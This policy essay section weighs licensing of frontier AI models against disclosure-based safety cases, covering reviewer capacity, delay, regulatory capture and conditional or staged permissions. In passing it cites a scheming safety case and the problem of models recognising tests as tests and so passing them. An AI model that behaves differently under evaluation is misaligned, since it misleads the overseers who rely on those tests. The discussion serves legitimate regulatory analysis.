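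Licensing would also let reviewers refuse approval without having to prove that a model is dangerous. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, and they could only recommend that the company clarify this. A licensing authority could have sent the case back and kept the model off the market until the company answered.

Governments can already stop models by cruder means than licensing. In June 2026, American export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks, The News International reports. Export law was not designed to test safety arguments, so a developer in that position cannot restore access by submitting a safety case. A licensing regime with written criteria would be stricter and more predictable for developers.

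### Objections and replies

There is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. used illustrative limits that differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the Code lets each company choose its own. A licensing authority would have to set a limit, and no developer could show by testing alone that it met a very low one.

This is a good argument against a purely numerical licence, but not for leaving things as they are. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on the public's behalf. The companies could agree on a level among themselves, but Crowell & Moring warn that standard-setting meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A public authority could set a common standard without that antitrust risk, and could ask for a "reasonable expectation"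 of safety, as the NRC did when proof was impossible.

The shortage of qualified reviewers is easier to estimate. The chairs who drafted the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that the Commission would lose the best candidates unless it paid more and hired faster. They expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies.

Suppose 15 companies each submit four reports a year, and each report covers four risks. Reviewing Google DeepMind's case, which covered one risk, took about 16 person-weeks. At that rate, reviewing all the reports would take roughly 3,800 person-weeks a year, or a little over 80 full-time reviewers. That is fewer than the chairs asked for in their proposed unit, so the job looks possible, though the estimate allows only one round of questions and the reviewers would need skills for which AI companies pay very well.

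The Trump administration's main concern is delay. It has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and the president prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". Delay can also make people less safe. Lehane cites the "defenders window" described by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which is the limited time in which advanced AI can help people secure critical systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. If a review holds back a model for six months while a comparable one becomes downloadable elsewhere, defenders lose those months and the public gains little.

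This is more serious when the licensed companies have a smaller lead. Companies a year ahead could go through a three-month review and still be ahead, and an authority could use the time to give defenders early access under supervision. But if the lead is only a few weeks, a national licence would mostly delay the companies that obey it. Lehane and others therefore want compatible international standards, but negotiating them may take longer than the lead lasts.

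Critics of safety cases also say that a licence might reassure people without protecting them. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case did this, and Leveson thinks that asking anyone to argue for safety invites bias. Licensing could make the problem worse, because a company that needs approval for a release has more reason to leave out a weakness, and approval gives the government's backing to whatever case the company submits. The best response is to have people argue against the case, through dissent reports or a hearing like the one planned for Yucca Mountain, though a hearing adds to the delay. The criticism also applies to the existing laws, since companies already produce documents that nobody has to find convincing before release.

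According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for large safety teams, and both are helping to shape the rules that would govern them. Informal arrangements can also favour big companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller developers about a federal framework that the government had not published.

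Lehane replies that the requirements should apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. That line is hard to draw. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well. A capability threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would have to cover any that built a dangerous model, because the danger does not depend on the company's revenue.

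### Designs between disclosure and licensing

A government could start with an acceptance review for AI. A developer would submit its safety case before release, and an official would check that it contained the required parts: a definition of the system, an argument for each named risk, the elicitation methods, the raw samples, and the conditions under which the case expires. The developer could not release the model until it had supplied them all. A few trained staff could probably complete a review in days, and they would not need to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

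The EU could do this with a modest change to its existing procedure. The Commission could end the 15-day grace period and make a complete Model Report a condition of release. An acceptance review would have caught the Nimrod's open hazards, but it would not catch a well-presented argument based on tests that the model had recognised as tests. The authority would also have to keep telling the public that an accepted safety case does not mean the model is safe.

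Requiring permission at set stages would address dangers that arise before release. A developer might need approval before a training run in which the model uses tools, before using the model for its own research, and before selling it. Before training, nobody can test abilities the model does not yet have, so the safety case would have to rely on containment, monitoring and a plan for stopping the run. Test results would matter more at later stages.

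OpenAI already requires internal safety reviews between stages, so an outside authority could take over some of those decisions without creating new ones. Approving every research task would be too much work, so it would be more practical to approve a whole type of run, with limits on the tools and the number of agents.

A third approach is to approve a model only for the uses its evidence supports. Heron's developer tested it without web access, so a regulator could approve it for use without web access and require new tests before the developer added a search tool. Other conditions could limit who may use the model, cap the number of agents working together or set an expiry date. The developer could then sell the restricted model sooner, and would have a commercial reason to produce the missing evidence.

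The Code contains a weak version of conditional permission. A company that makes a significant change to its model must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the change, but the company decides whether the result is acceptable. Under conditional permission, the authority would decide, and it would need access to logs or an evaluator inside the company to check that the company was staying within the limits.

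Nobody can enforce conditions like these on a model that people can download, so an authority would have to decide whether the model was safe however it was configured. It would often conclude that the most capable models were not. Lehane opposes letting safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name", and argues that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier, and a conditional licence would then restrict them much more than hosted models.
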